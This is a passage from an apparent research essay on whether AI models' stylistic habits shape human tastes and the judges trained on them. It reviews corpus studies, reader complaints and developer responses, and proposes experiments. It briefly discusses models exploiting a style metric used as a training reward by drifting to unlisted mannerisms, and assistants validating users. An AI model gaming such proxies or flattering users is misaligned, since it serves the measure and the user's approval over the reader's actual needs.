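These results describe people's preferences at one point in time. Human judges would contribute to a runaway only if they came to like a trait more as they saw more of it. They could also come to like it less, in which case they would restrain the trait better than a judge whose preferences stayed constant.

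#### Changes in how people write and speak

There is good evidence that language models have changed the text people publish. Kobak and colleagues examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and looked for words that appeared more often than expected from earlier years. For example, if 10% of abstracts would normally contain at least one word from some list, and 23.5% do, then something has altered at least 13.5% of them. They used this kind of reasoning to estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024.

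Kousha and Thelwall found similar increases in six scholarly databases, and the words associated with AI also appeared together more often. Wu and colleagues point out that this could happen because models wrote the text, because authors used them for light editing, or because authors had begun to imitate the style. Only imitation would involve a change in the authors themselves, and even that wouldn't show that they liked the style more.

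Authors may not have chosen the changes. Abdulhai and colleagues found that when people asked a model only to correct grammar, its edits still shifted their intended meaning. Someone who accepts an edited abstract containing "delve" may not have noticed the word.

Speech is better evidence, because nobody edits a conversation before the listener hears it. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that words ChatGPT favours abruptly became more common in recorded academic talks after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that a model helped to write, though the researchers also looked at podcasts, where scripts are less common. Even if speakers picked up the words from AI text, people often adopt words through exposure without preferring them, so a rater who has started saying "meticulous" won't necessarily give a higher score to an answer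 that contains it.

Sourati and colleagues studied variety in writing instead of particular words, using more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. When models rewrote existing texts, the variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50%, which shows that models can reduce variety. The historical record is less clear. Variance fell sharply on Reddit after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but in papers on the preprint server arXiv it had begun to fall before the launch.

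Lost variety could make human labels a weaker check on a judge's biases even if nobody's taste changed. If both the models and the people who write example answers converge on one style, raters will seldom compare an answer in that style with one that lacks it, so their labels will do little to correct a judge that favours it.

#### Readers who tire of the style

Many people complain about recognisable AI prose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #176 Part 1* (2026) that AI writing, and Claude's in particular, was becoming harder not to notice and "increasingly a tough read". He also wondered whether people who minded were unusual. Wu and colleagues collected 28 online discussions and reviews in English and Chinese, which include complaints about constant praise, needless explanation and stock contrasts, but also praise for clearer writing in recent models. People with strong feelings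 about a habit are more likely to post about it, so the collection can't show how common either reaction is.

Some of this distaste seems to reach developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* lists "collaboration style" as an area of improvement, alongside coding and factuality, and OpenAI has shown examples in which the newer models avoid stock terms and low-value detail. Wu and colleagues report that Anthropic also addresses complaints about opaque phrasing and jargon on its release page for Opus 5.5. If developers pass such complaints on to their judges, the judges will reward a habit less once it becomes conspicuous. The coupling would then be negative, as in chase-away selection.

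Resistance of this kind can create new quirks. One Hacker News user found GPT-6 Astra's prose denser and harder to read than that of earlier GPT models, and guessed that OpenAI was trying to save tokens. This is only one user's impression, but it fits a familiar problem in which a correction for padding rewards compression beyond the point where it helps the reader.

Automatic measures of AI style could have a similar effect. EQ-Bench's Slop Score, for example, counts overused words, certain contrasts and common three-word phrases in creative writing and essays. It is useful for describing existing models, but as a training reward it would push a model toward any mannerism missing from the list. It would also penalise some good sentences that use a contrast to draw a real distinction. One of the Chinese writers in the review made the same point, noting that people also use the constructions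 readers now associate with AI.

#### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures a change in preference caused by exposure to a model's habits. The corpus studies measure usage. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to validating or less validating advice, but they measured judgments about a conflict and ratings of the assistant, so their results can't show whether the experience strengthened people's taste for validation. The complaints may reflect a change in taste, or they may come from people who always disliked the style and now see more of it.

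An experiment could copy biologists' method for studying learned mate preferences, in which sisters grow up among males with different ornaments. Researchers would randomly assign people to use an assistant with a particular habit, or an otherwise identical one without it, for several weeks. Both groups would then choose the answer they prefer from pairs that differ only in that habit. If the exposed group chose answers with the habit more often than the other group, the coupling between model habits and human tastes would be positive; if less often, people would be developing resistance. Detecting a difference between choice rates of 50% and 55% would take about 1,560 people per group if each person made one choice, and fewer if each judged many pairs.

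A cheaper but less reliable approach is to use Arena's votes. Its analysts could estimate $\gamma$ for each month and see whether the appeal of length or formatting rose or fell as models used more of it. Changes in who visits the site and what they ask would complicate the result. $\gamma$ could also fall because extra length had become less useful, even if tastes stayed the same, so the analysts would need some pairs in which the longer answer adds only padding.
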